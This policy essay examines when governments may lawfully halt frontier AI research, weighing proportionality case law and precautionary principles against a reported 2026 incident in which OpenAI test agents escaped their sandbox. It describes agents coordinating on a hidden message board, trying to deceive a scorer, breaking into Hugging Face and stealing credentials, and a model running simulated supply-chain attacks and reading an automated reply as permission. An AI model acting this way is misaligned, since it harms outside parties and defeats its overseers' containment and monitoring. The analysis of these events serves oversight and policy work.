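# When Governments Should Halt Frontier AI Research: Evidence, Proportionality and Precaution

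## What it means for a government to halt AI research

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models by running very large computations on specialised chips. They then test the models, use them internally and sell access to them. Most countries require no licence for this work, and nearly all of it is lawful. A government halts such work when it issues a binding order that stops all or part of an experiment, temporarily or permanently.

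Requests to stop AI research came before orders to stop it. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development, but no pause followed, as Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) note in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*. Unlike a letter, a government order is binding, so the officials who issue one need a justification that letter-writers do not.

If a company has broken a rule, a government can cite that rule to justify stopping its experiment. Stopping an experiment that breaks no law is harder to justify. Officials may have a test result, an employee's warning, or a message from the company that its model has recently gained a new ability. This information may be wrong, or it may be right but describe a danger that the company already has under control. Governments therefore have to decide what officials must know before they stop a lawful experiment, and how much of it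 they may stop based on what they know.

### Training, testing, internal use and release

A government order to halt AI research can cover four activities: training, testing, internal use and release. In training, a developer uses computation to adjust the billions of numbers inside a model (its weights) until the model performs well. In testing, the developer or an outside evaluator gives the model tasks to find out what it can do, sometimes with its safeguards switched off. Internal use begins when the company's staff give an unreleased model real work, such as writing software or helping to build the next model. In release, the company gives outsiders access to the model.

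Safety law for ordinary products focuses on the moment when a product reaches its buyers. That made sense for AI when models only answered questions, because an unreleased model could do outsiders little harm. It makes less sense now that developers run models as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent in a badly isolated test can reach other people's computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Internal use carries a similar risk, for longer and often with real passwords, and so does training in which the model practises with live tools. Loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against its operators' instructions in a way they cannot promptly stop, can therefore happen before a model is released. A thief can also copy an unreleased model, since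 it is stored as a file.

The effect of a halt depends on which activity the order names. Stopping a training run prevents the company from creating a more capable model but doesn't affect the version it has already saved. Stopping a test removes the danger of running it, but also means losing whatever researchers would have learned. A ban on release doesn't change anything inside the laboratory.

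### Trigger, standard of proof and exit condition

The trigger is the fact or finding that permits or requires an authority to act. It can be an event, such as an agent reaching an outside network, or a capability threshold, which is a level of measured ability at which stronger safeguards or a stop are required. It can also be a gap in the evidence, such as when a developer has failed to show that its isolation measures work.

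The standard of proof is how strong the evidence for the trigger must be before the authority may act. Lawyers have a familiar scale, from "reasonable grounds to suspect" through "more likely than not" to "beyond reasonable doubt". The standard means little until one knows what it attaches to. Reasonable grounds to suspect that a model *can* write working attack code are easy to come by. Evidence that the model will more likely than not *cause* serious damage is very hard to come by, and a legislature that picks one formula over the other has settled most future cases in advance. (The burden of proof is a separate matter. It settles who has to produce the evidence.)

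A halt's exit condition is the finding or date that ends it. Without one, a temporary halt can become a ban through neglect.

British sanctions law has all of these parts, and it is a fair comparison for lawful research because ministers use it against people whom nobody accuses of wrongdoing. The UK Supreme Court's *Shvidler (App) v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025) concerned a businessman whose assets the Foreign Secretary froze a month after Russia invaded Ukraine. The trigger is that the person is "involved" in a listed activity or associated with someone who is, and the standard is reasonable grounds to suspect this. The minister must revoke the freeze if its conditions are not met, and the person may ask for revocation at any time. In 2022 Parliament repealed ministers' duty to review every asset freeze every three years, so ending a freeze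 now depends far more on the sanctioned person asking. Courts can award damages only for bad faith, capped at £10,000 in most cases. Under an AI law on this model, a company whose training run officials stopped by mistake would bear nearly all of the loss.

### The range of measures

Officials who are worried about an experiment have more choices than stopping it or leaving it alone.

| Measure | What the authority orders | Effect on the experiment |
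| --- | --- | --- |
| Request for information | The company answers questions about a run or a test result | Continues unchanged |
| Reporting duty | The company reports listed events and results as they occur | Continues, with officials watching |
| Added safeguards | The company isolates its test computers better, guards the weights, or has staff approve an agent's actions | Continues, at more cost |
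| Limit on computing power or network access | The company uses fewer chips, or disconnects the model from the internet | Continues in a smaller or closed form |
| Temporary pause | The company stops until a date or a finding | Stops and may resume |
| Ban | The company stops for good | Ends |

Only limits, pauses and bans are halts, and a limit is a partial one. The ranking is rough because a measure's duration matters as much as its type. A five-year cap on computing power can burden a developer far more than a two-week pause, and a pause "until the company proves the model safe" may never end if nobody knows what would count as proof.

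### The proportionality test

In *Shvidler*, the UK Supreme Court set out four conditions for a measure to be proportionate: its aim must be important enough to justify interfering with a fundamental right, the measure must be rationally connected to that aim, there must be no less intrusive measure that could have achieved the aim equally well, and the measure must strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests. The European Convention on Human Rights protects companies' possessions as well as people's, so an order forbidding a developer to use its own computers would very probably have to meet these conditions. American courts review government action under other tests, but the four conditions are a useful checklist anywhere.

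In a hypothetical case, a company is halfway through training a model. Tests of the half-trained version show that it can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used server software, and the test computers are connected to the internet. A minister proposes to stop the training run for six months.

The aim, protecting other people's computers from intrusion, is clearly important enough.

The order to stop training is only weakly connected to the immediate danger, which comes from testing the version that already exists. The company could continue those tests while training was paused. To justify the order, the minister would need evidence that further training adds to the danger. Judges disagree about how good that evidence must be. Lord Leggatt, dissenting in *Shvidler*, found the government's reasons to be "no more than armchair theories", but the majority required less. Solicitors Journal's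 *Sanctions after Shvidler* recommends his passage to lawyers who want to challenge such evidence in future. The minister may also have to justify stopping one company and not its rivals. In *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty’s Treasury (No 2)* (2013), the UK Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, an order that cut one Iranian bank off from Britain's financial markets, largely because comparable banks posed the same risk and the Treasury had left them alone. If three other developers are running the same tests over the same kind of connection, a minister who stops only one developer would need to explain why.

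The six-month stop fails the test of less intrusive measures because the minister could instead require the company to disconnect the test computers and let an outside team check the isolation. But this alternative has to protect as well as the stop would. If the model has shown that it can get through this sort of isolation, disconnection will not be enough, and a pause in testing becomes defensible.

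The last test is fair balance, which even a necessary measure can fail. The minister must weigh the lost months, and the software repairs the model might have made possible, against the probability and size of an intrusion. Comparing the two possible mistakes, halting needlessly and allowing an intrusion, requires a more detailed method than the word "fair" provides. A short pause in testing that ends once an isolation check succeeds would probably pass, but the six-month stop to training would not.

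Judges make this assessment themselves, but on national security they give ministers wide discretion, because ministers answer to the public and have experts and secret information that courts lack. It is doubtful how far that reasoning applies to frontier AI, where the developer has the model, the test records and many of the experts. A court might still defer to ministers, since it would know less than either the government or the developer.

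In *Bank Mellat*, the UK Supreme Court also held, by six votes to three, that the Treasury should have given the bank a hearing before making the order against it. That duty does not apply where a hearing would be impractical or would defeat the order's purpose. A government could rely on this exception to stop an agent that is attacking a stranger's network, but hardly to impose a six-month halt on training. The order against the bank would also have lapsed after 28 days if Parliament had not approved it.

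### Weak and strong precaution

The proportionality test works best when officials can estimate how large a danger is, but often they cannot. The precautionary principle is the view that serious possible harm can justify action before scientists have settled the question. It has weak and strong versions, and the standard examples are two environmental texts.

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) states the weak version of the precautionary principle. It applies only where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage". In those cases, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures, but the principle does not require anyone to halt anything.

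A meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, produced the strong version of the precautionary principle. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, published the text as *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). It states that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and that the activity's proponents, not the public, bear the burden of proof. The definition does not mention cost, and a critical paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that it is not limited to serious or irreversible damage.

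The Wingspread text also leaves open how much the proponent must prove, and much of the later dispute is about this. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, takes the strong version to require regulation even where nobody can show that significant harm is likely. He calls it paralysing because regulation creates risks too, so a principle that forbids risky action forbids regulation along with everything else. The invented case above has the same problem, since halting a model that finds software flaws keeps it from attackers but leaves the flaws in place.

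Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, responds by defining the principle more narrowly. Regulation is presumed to apply when an activity poses *serious* threats, even if scientists do not fully understand them, and the activity's proponent must overcome that presumption. The proponent could do so by proving that the benefits outweigh the costs, which is demanding but possible, unlike proving that there will be no harm at all. Sachs adds that American law already works this way for new medicines, whose makers must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before selling them.

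This answers the charge that strong precaution would paralyze the release of products, but it may not answer the same charge about research. A drug maker meets its burden of proof with data from trials, so someone has to allow the trials first. A developer required to prove a model safe before testing it could need the test results to get permission to run the test.

Philosophers have tried to define when extreme caution is rational. One proposed rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates the rule's weakness. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and another yields 15 or 5. A decision-maker following maximin picks the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore defends the rule only when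 the probabilities are unknown or very insecure, the decision-makers care little for gains above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. For frontier AI, the condition about gains is the contentious one. People who expect AI to cure diseases care a great deal about gains above the minimum, so they can reject maximin without denying any of the dangers.

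Druzin and colleagues argue from the size of the possible harm rather than its probability. They write that most experts who warn of human extinction through AI do not claim that it is likely, only that nobody can discount it. They conclude that the precautionary principle and the right to life oblige states to regulate AI development. Even if they are right, a duty to regulate falls well short of a duty to halt any particular experiment, which would require evidence about that experiment.

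### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, sets out the opposite default for AI in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022). He calls it permissionless innovation, which he defines as the idea that the law should generally permit experiments with new technologies and treat innovation as "innocent until proven guilty".

His main argument is that engineers learn how systems fail by running them, so a rule that forbids trial and error also keeps them from learning how to make the systems safer. This loss is hard to see because it consists of things that never happened. He adds that rules written in advance guard against some harms that never occur and overlook others that nobody foresaw. He would rather rely on remedies after the event, such as lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection.

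Thierer accepts precaution in some cases. He reserves the most extreme controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb", and puts autonomous weapons in that class. Because these criteria are joined by "or", a catastrophic harm qualifies, read literally, even if it is improbable, so the most worrying frontier experiments might qualify too. Yet he also insists that critics prove a risk by proper analysis and not merely suppose one, which would exclude most of those experiments. He was writing in 2022 about AI in general, and he is surely right that the vast majority of AI applications are nothing like a hand grenade, but that does not help with the few that might be. Remedies after the event work only if someone survives to sue and money can repair the damage.

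Bullock (2026), a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, rejects both of these defaults. With Christoph Winter he proposes "radical optionality", under which governments avoid heavy regulation for now while they build the ability to regulate well later. They would start with milder measures, such as reporting duties, transparency rules and whistleblower protection, and fund the hiring of people who can understand the information they receive. Without such measures, officials deciding on a halt may never learn of a dangerous experiment, or may learn of it only from a company that chooses what to tell them. Bullock concedes that, to a libertarian, this looks like giving the government a power it will find reasons to use, but he thinks the risk is worth taking. His proposal is about acquiring the power to act and does not settle what finding should lead a government to use it.

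## The July 2026 test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

Before OpenAI releases a model, it measures how well the model can find and exploit software flaws. In one such test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must break into it and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards that stop its released models from helping with attacks, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. It relied instead on isolating each agent in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no direct internet access. The agents should have had no contact with each other.

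In July 2026 the isolation failed. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can buy in a more restricted form, and a research model that only a few employees used and OpenAI never intended to release. A law that applied only at release would not have covered the research model, which did most of the damage.

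### Warnings from May to early July

The trouble began in training, two months before the attack. On 8 May an agent received a task that depended on files it could not access. It tried to reach the internet through a shared service that supplied the agents with software packages, but failed. On 12 May another agent left a note on the service asking for a missing file, and agents in separate sandboxes were soon using the service as a message board. By 26 May some of them had reached the internet through it. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this around the same time.

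No authority could have known about it without a rule requiring companies to report near misses. Yet a small intervention would have achieved the most at this point. The research model was in training during these weeks, and OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded it for getting around obstacles in ways nobody intended. Such behaviour became more common as one of the training runs went on. Closing the route through the package service would have removed one opportunity to learn it. The evidence at the time would have justified closing that route, but probably not ordering OpenAI to stop training.

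On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator control of the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's staff, who traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the service to exchange messages and move around the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

This was the clearest missed chance. OpenAI's staff had reasonable grounds to suspect that the isolation had failed, and stopping one test run would have caused little disruption. They had much weaker grounds to expect an attack on another company, but they did not need to expect one to justify stopping, because agents with their safeguards off were practising attacks and had already crossed a boundary meant to contain them. An official with the same information could have defended an order to stop the run until OpenAI repaired the isolation, but no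 official had that information.

The package service crashed late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken it over, so they shut it down and revoked the agents' credentials. They blocked the routes they knew of, told the software's maker about the flaw on 6 July, and let the cyber tests resume on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or how much it mattered, although responders had seen it on 27 June. A duty to report incidents to a government would not have helped much here, because the people who would have filed the report did not have the facts.

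The restart on 7 July was the last decision that could have prevented the attack. OpenAI had closed the old routes without establishing that agents could not find new ones. An authority that knew of the 5 July findings could have blocked the restart until an outside team had tried and failed to escape the sandbox. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, less than two days after OpenAI brought the rebuilt service online.

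### The attack of 11 to 13 July

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, later examined the agents' messages and transcripts. They report in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in this round of testing. About 1,200 of them found a new message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it by 13 July. About 700 then took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

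Many of these agents had impossible tasks because ExploitGym's makers had included some flaws that nobody can exploit. The agents found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But in their written reasoning, they assumed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they began looking for ways to deceive it. They turned to Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

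When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, on 21 July, it gave a different motive, saying the models had broken in to steal test solutions. A government that based an order on that account in July might have required the wrong remedy, such as keeping the answers off the internet. That would remove a motive for stealing them but would not stop agents from trying to deceive a scorer.

On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. By the afternoon of 11 July agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and within 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of its machines. By the time Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, they had run code on 41 servers, taken passwords and some internal data, and copied four private collections of source code.

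OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible. A halt on 8, 9 or 10 July would have prevented the break-in, but nobody knew enough to order one. OpenAI has since extended a monitoring system that reads agents' written reasoning, and it estimates, with hindsight, that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Even if that is right, a company could stop a test within a day, but a minister could hardly receive a report, check it and issue an order in that time. To prevent an attack this fast, a government would have to require companies in advance to monitor their agents and stop them without waiting for instructions.

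OpenAI has now adopted a rule of this kind. If staff receive a serious alert and cannot confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This is strong precaution on a small scale, since the activity stops unless someone shows that the alarm is false. The rule is practical because a mistaken pause wastes only some hours of computing.

### How the attack came to light

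When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents and stated that the company did not know which model powered it. Hugging Face had already informed law enforcement. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed the attack only to "an AI agent framework".

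From 16 July at the latest, an authority could have had good evidence of harm without knowing which developer to order to stop. It could have reached the right one only by stopping cyber tests at every developer, which a court would probably have found disproportionate. A halt also would not have helped Hugging Face, which had already ended the intrusion itself.

It would have helped OpenAI, whose test was still running. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July agents using a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours agents read 956 passwords and other secrets belonging to OpenAI.

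OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files they had stored. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a reconstruction from OpenAI's talk at a security conference on 5 August, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already done so. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. A government could not have named the developer in an order until then, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, so a halt could only have prevented a repetition.

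Governments may learn of a breach late even when the affected system is their own. The Australian government did not learn what had happened in the breach of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, until September. Existing reporting requirements also have wide gaps. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but its category for loss of control covers only cases that cause death or bodily injury. That category excludes a break-in that injures nobody, even if it reveals a lot about the developer's safeguards.

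### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

OpenAI itself made every decision to stop work after the incident. Several concerned reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | How the stop ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19–20 July | The ExploitGym test | No announced restart |
| 25 July | All training and use of the research model and models derived from it | No announced restart |
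| August | Reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release | After two weeks |
| August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | OpenAI let it start on 28 August |
| 20 September | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, without live internet access |

OpenAI had difficulty shutting down the research model. Its teams reported on 23 July that everything running on that family of models was off, but on 29 July they found another version still running. If a developer needs more than a week to find all the running copies of its own model, an inspector checking compliance with a halt would need extensive access to the developer's systems.

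*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August, attributes that month's pauses to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence about the hacking ability of an upcoming model, Astra. Heath's (2026) headline, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, is a fair description, because OpenAI slowed some of its work and continued the rest.

Another escape led to a wider pause in September. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models and said it would resume once it was confident that it had added enough safeguards, which left OpenAI alone to judge when the pause should end.

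The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the pause to test its defences. It set teams of agents to escape from its research environments, and some of them reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had found, improved its monitoring and its ability to shut agents down, and resumed training after 11 days. The models now practise on stored copies of web pages. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* quotes OpenAI's view that, for now, "the responsible approach is to conduct frontier model training with no internet access".

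OpenAI had much better evidence for this restart than for the one on 7 July, because it had looked for unknown escape routes as well as blocking known ones. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents also found a dangerous flaw during the exercise in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, whose maintainers have since released corrected versions. A ban on running the models at all would have prevented these discoveries. A government that imposes a halt after an escape should therefore exempt containment tests, provided they run in a more secure environment than the one the agents escaped from.

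No one outside OpenAI judged its restart. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

### The limits of the outside investigation

METR and Redwood's investigation is the best independent evidence about the July attack, but OpenAI set its limits. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and studied about 1,300 transcripts. These were so many and so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the damage to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. Almost everything they reviewed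 dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

The agreement also excluded several questions: how well the safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, whether similar incidents had occurred, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. An official deciding on a halt would most want answers to these questions, but for most of them the public has only OpenAI's own account. That account is often unflattering to the company, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew its list of missed warnings from it, but OpenAI still chose which of its mistakes to examine.

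The investigators took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, but they depend on companies inviting them in. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from doing so, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A reader commenting on the online version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* proposed that the law compel companies to accept an investigation once an incident passes a set level of severity. American air crash investigators already have this kind of authority and do not need an airline's permission to publish.

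### Official responses

In early September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for consumer protection and competition, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, though the incident may have changed its direction. Lawmakers have since drafted a bill on emergency shutdowns.

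On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large, and that it violates the state's Unfair Competition Law. He calls the attack "one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI answers that it has been open about the problem and that Bonta is singling it out over something every major developer has encountered. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state also seeks secure testing, better monitoring and $2,500 for each violation, according to Bonk (2026) in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking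 incident*.

If the court agrees with Bonta, some tests that looked lawful in July were unlawful, and the state could restrict similar tests without any new power to halt research. The suit is also the kind of after-the-fact remedy that Adam Thierer prefers to advance controls. It came four months after the attack, but the delay is tolerable here because Hugging Face survived and can measure its losses.

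### Severity, recurrence and cause

The incident shows that frontier models can break into a real company without human direction. It also shows that a leading developer's isolation of its models can fail, and that the developer may not notice for more than a week.

The test is weaker evidence of how bad such an event could be. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download, and OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers. Still, the agents gained enough control to alter parts of Hugging Face's computing systems, and a poisoned file on a site that so many developers rely on could have spread widely. Nobody has established whether the agents would have poisoned a file if that had served their task. They often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds, but more than 90 per cent of those active on the message board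 when the attack began joined in. This is worrying evidence that the agents were ready to steal information, but an official would need further evidence to infer that they were ready to cause physical harm.

There is more evidence about recurrence. Different models caused trouble on 19 July and 20 September, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That number gives little indication of how serious the episodes were. OpenAI stated on 28 July that it had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face attack, though its review was unfinished. Outsiders also can't calculate a rate from the number, because they don't know how many agents OpenAI has run.

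In its own July tests, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, about 8 per cent. The count does not establish that any of those actions was dangerous, and a different test could produce a very different rate. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute the July attack to one company's bad luck. It also implies that a rule halting tests after any unsanctioned action would soon halt the government's own tests.

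The appropriate government order depends on whether the model or its containment was at fault. If the containment failed, the less intrusive remedy is to rebuild it and let the research continue. If training made the model likely to break out, stronger containment would only hold it for a while, and there is a case for stopping that model's training or use. OpenAI's evidence suggests that both were at fault. The containment failed because the package service gave supposedly isolated agents a shared space and a way out. But the research model had also been trained to be unusually persistent, and its training had rewarded it for exploiting unintended routes.

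The conditions of the test made the break-in more likely. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and no model had solved any of 198 of them. Those 198 were 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. In later experiments, OpenAI made the preliminary finding that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software it gives its customers. If that result holds up, the same model can be dangerous in a test and much safer in ordinary use, so an order to stop one would not automatically justify stopping the other.

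The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's view that an investigation should trace this kind of behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's repairs address the cause. METR expects this to take weeks or months, so a government acting on 21 July would not have known the cause. It could have justified stopping the test and suspending the research model based on what OpenAI had already admitted, with an early date for reviewing both measures. To stop OpenAI's other training runs, it would have needed evidence that they were producing the same behaviour, and nobody outside OpenAI could look for that evidence in July.

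## GPT-6 Astra: stopping work because danger could not be ruled out

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, although the model had not attacked anyone. Early tests suggested that Astra might be exceptionally good at hacking, and OpenAI's rules called for precautions before this was certain. A company sets out such rules in a safety framework, which specifies in advance what abilities would make a model dangerous, how the company will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. A government that wanted to halt research at a capability threshold would have to write similar rules.

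### How OpenAI's framework turns test results into action

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement abilities. It aims to prevent severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind of ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create an unprecedented danger, so OpenAI must have the safeguards in place while it is still developing the model.

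A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find zero-day flaws (those unknown to the software's maker) and turn them into working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, choosing in advance a score on each that would suggest a model has crossed a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, which can ask experts to study the model more closely and then recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The chief executive's office appoints the advisory group's members and may act without consulting them.

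If a model is Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this means the halt ends once OpenAI has written those measures down. Another clause requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, but the framework does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that they work. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes from this omission that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

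OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting it on 18 August, eleven days after Astra raised the question of whether a model had reached that level.

### "Cannot rule out" as a standard of proof

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. It paused activities involving the model that lacked its new security controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the weights. Work that met the requirements could continue.

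The "cannot rule out" standard puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the model is safe, so work stops when the evidence is inconclusive. If OpenAI's experts had put the chance that Astra was Critical at 20 per cent, work would have continued under a rule that required the danger to be more likely than not. But 20 per cent is far too high if the company must rule the danger out, and work would stop until there was better evidence or better safeguards.

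Taken literally, this rule would stop nearly everything, because no test can completely rule out an ability. OpenAI treats any test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, since somebody may later find better tools or instructions for it. OpenAI avoided this problem by acting only after strong preliminary results. A law would need the same first step, shifting the burden to the developer only after some positive sign of the ability. It would then resemble Noah Sachs's version of strong precaution, in which a serious threat creates a presumption that the proponent can overcome.

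A standard this low is easier to defend when the measure is mild. Moving work to a more secure environment delays it without destroying it, and OpenAI moved safety research first. The burden was still substantial. OpenAI reported on 18 August that a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still paused, and that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computation needed to run the models it covered. An order to abandon Astra on the same evidence would have been much harder to justify.

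The standard also concerned what Astra *could* do, and nobody can reliably estimate from that how much harm it would probably cause. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with nuclear power, where engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail and estimate a probability for each. No such list exists for a general-purpose model working in open-ended settings, and experts have not agreed on an alternative method.

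### From a suspicion to a finding

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, its first model to reach that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra's training data might have included the test material, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it discovered and used two zero-day flaws in the process. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

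These results are impressive, but they do not obviously meet the definition, which refers to *many* critical systems and to attacks of all severity levels. OpenAI gave details of a browser and an operating system. It judged the evidence as a whole, as its framework allows, but a company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have used the same wording to argue that its model fell short. A government threshold would need named tests and pass marks, chosen before the results came in.

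OpenAI released Astra two days later. The framework permits release despite a Critical finding once the company judges its safeguards sufficient. OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disguised harmful requests, while Sol refused 59 per cent. OpenAI also added separate filters to catch requests that Astra did not refuse. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

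### Simulated attacks on forbidden targets

Before the release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Astra would attack targets outside its task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people then install.

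OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated test in which AISI gave the model a difficult cybersecurity exercise. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models generated the response to every action. Astra wrote malicious code for an open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It created fake identities and made harmless contributions to win the developers' trust. In some runs, its fake accounts argued against security reviewers who had correctly spotted the problem.

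Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The attack rate depended heavily on the instructions. The system card reports attacks in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent, when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It does not explain how the 12 per cent relates to the 29.2 per cent that AISI published later that month, so an official would have to ask what AISI counted in each case before relying on either number. Clearer instructions look like an easy and effective remedy, but if the rate of 2 in 500 held outside the simulation, 10,000 agents would still carry out about 40 such attacks. OpenAI ran tens of thousands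 of agents in its July test.

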